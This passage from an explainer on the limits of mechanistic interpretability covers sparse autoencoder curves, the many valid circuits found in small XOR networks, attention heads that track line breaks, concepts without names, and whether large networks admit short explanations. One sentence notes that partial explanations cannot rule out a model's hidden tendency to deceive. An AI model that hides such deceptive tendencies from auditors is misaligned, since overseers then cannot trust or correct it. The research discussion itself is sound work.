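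Bhalla and colleagues suggest that this explains some known problems with SAEs. Dictionaries may differ between training runs because there are many equally good ways to divide up a curve. Steering with a single latent may work badly because it pushes the activation off the curve. The researchers could sometimes recover a whole curve by looking at which latents tended to be active together and which tended not to. They found one curve this way that they hadn't been looking for, which represents uncertainty in scientific measurements. But they consider the approach unreliable, because many latents respond to more than one thing.

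### Many explanations that pass the same tests

Researchers who find an explanation that fits a network may not be able to rule out others. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for rival explanations in networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. They trained it on XOR, which outputs yes when exactly one input is on. A network can compute XOR in several ways. For example, "A or B, but not both" always gives the same answer as "A without B, or B without A".

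Researchers ran every possible subnetwork of a trained network by itself and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then listed the logical roles that each neuron could have. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0 when both inputs are off, 0.4 when one is on and 1 when both are on. The neuron computes OR if any activation above 0.2 counts as "yes", but AND if the cutoff is 0.7. The 85 subnetworks averaged 536 consistent interpretations each, or more than 45,000 in total.

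The researchers also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and looking for neurons that matched each algorithm's intermediate steps under intervention. Both algorithms matched perfectly, and there were 159 ways in total to map them onto the network.

The median number of interpreted circuits rose from 38 to 910,000 as the networks' hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Training a network on up to four logical tasks at once reduced the number, which suggests that richer behavior leaves fewer possible explanations. But a network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones still had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers.

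These totals include circuits that differ by only one neuron or connection. The circuit test is also fairly weak, since it checks only whether a circuit gives the right answers when everything else is removed. Requiring that the unused parts be removable in any combination, as VPD does, would probably eliminate many of the circuits. Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't always narrow the choice to one. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives an example in which a symmetry of the network swaps the two simplest explanations, so there is no principled reason to prefer either.

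Méloux and colleagues also consider the reply that having several valid explanations may be harmless. Physicists can describe the same motion with Lagrangian or Hamiltonian mechanics, which start from different quantities but make the same predictions. Similarly, someone who only wants to predict or control a network could use any explanation that works.

Having several explanations of one network is not a problem as long as they agree about everything the person using them needs to know. Rival explanations of a network that computes XOR agree on all four combinations of inputs but may disagree about what happens if someone changes a neuron. Two explanations of a language model could agree on every prompt tested and disagree about an untested one, and an auditor would then need to know which was right.

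### Attention and long texts

An attention head's pattern is a table of numbers, so we can easily see which positions the head attends to. Explaining the pattern means finding out what in the query and the key made each score high or low. Attribution graphs hold the pattern fixed, so they don't explain it.

The study of line breaks includes one of the more complete explanations. Some heads compare the number of characters so far with the width of an earlier line. Their query and key matrices rotate one counting curve relative to the other, so that the score is highest when the line is nearly full. In a simplified version, a count of i has an angle of 2i degrees, a line width of k has an angle of 2k degrees, and the head turns the count forward by 10 degrees. The score is then

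cos(2(k − i) − 10°)

which is highest when k − i = 5, meaning that five characters remain. Other heads use different offsets, and together they give a more precise estimate than any one head could.

Gurnee and colleagues don't know how the model combines the lengths of several earlier lines into one estimate of the line width. It might use the longest line, or an average that favors recent ones. The counting is also spread over many heads. Five heads in the first layer estimate the count fairly well together, and eleven across the first two layers do better.

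Explaining attention gets harder as texts get longer. For a text of n tokens, each head computes n(n + 1)/2 scores, or about 50 million for 10,000 tokens. Most studies avoid this problem by using short prompts. Gupta and colleagues, for instance, used 16-token excerpts to study weekdays in ordinary text.

An attribution graph also explains only one output token at a time. Suppose an AI agent writes 5,000 tokens of reasoning and then makes a bad decision. A graph for the decision wouldn't explain why the agent wrote that reasoning. Researchers could make a graph for each token, but they have no established way to combine them into one explanation.

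### Concepts without a name

Some of what a network represents may not match any concept people have. When Engels, Michaud and colleagues searched GPT-2 for two-dimensional features, they ranked 1,000 groups of latents by how well each fit their definition. The group representing the days of the week ranked ninth. The researchers weren't sure whether they were failing to interpret some of the other high-scoring groups or whether there were few real two-dimensional features.

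A concept can also be easy to describe but hard to think of in advance. Gurnee and colleagues first tried to study line breaks with probes and patching, without an attribution graph. They made little progress because they trained probes for quantities that the model didn't represent cleanly. Few people would think to look for a feature that is active between the 35th and 55th characters of a line.

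Methods that produce words can still miss some concepts. The Jacobian lens can't name a concept that has no token of its own. A natural language autoencoder can use whole sentences, but it may replace an unfamiliar concept with a familiar one that is close enough for a good reconstruction.

### Whether a short description exists

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott raise a broader objection in their 2025 essay *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*. They argue that large networks are complex systems whose workings may have no explanation that is both accurate and short enough for a person to understand.

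A network with a trillion one-byte weights takes up a terabyte, while the text of a 300-page book takes up about 600 kilobytes, less than a millionth as much. Some information also can't be compressed. If a network has memorized the answers to a million unrelated yes-or-no questions, a description that includes every answer will usually need about a million bits, because there are 2^1,000,000 possible sets of answers and n bits can distinguish only 2ⁿ possibilities.

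However, an explanation of how the network retrieves the answers doesn't have to list them all. It could describe which parts store them and how later layers look them up. For addition modulo 113, a few trigonometric formulas explain what thousands of weights do. The length of an explanation also depends on its units. The counting curve, for example, is simpler to describe as one curve than as ten latents and all their connections.

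It is still unclear how much of a large language model can be shortened in these ways. The neuron counts for the Gemma 3 models suggest that complete explanations, at least those made of neurons, get longer as models grow. Méloux and colleagues cite research showing that some questions about circuits are computationally hard. Such results usually concern the worst case, and the questions may be easier for trained networks.

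One reply is that no single person needs to understand the complete explanation. AI agents could study the parts and answer questions about them, though people would need a way to check the answers. Another is that a partial explanation is often sufficient, although it can't rule out a hidden tendency to deceive. For example, Anthropic's researchers traced unexpected replies in Russian from an early version of Opus 4.6 to faulty training data without understanding the whole model.

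Hendrycks and Hiscott criticize attempts to explain a whole network by building up from its smallest parts. They don't object to reading activations, but recommend starting with broad concepts, such as honesty, and studying how a network represents them across many neurons.
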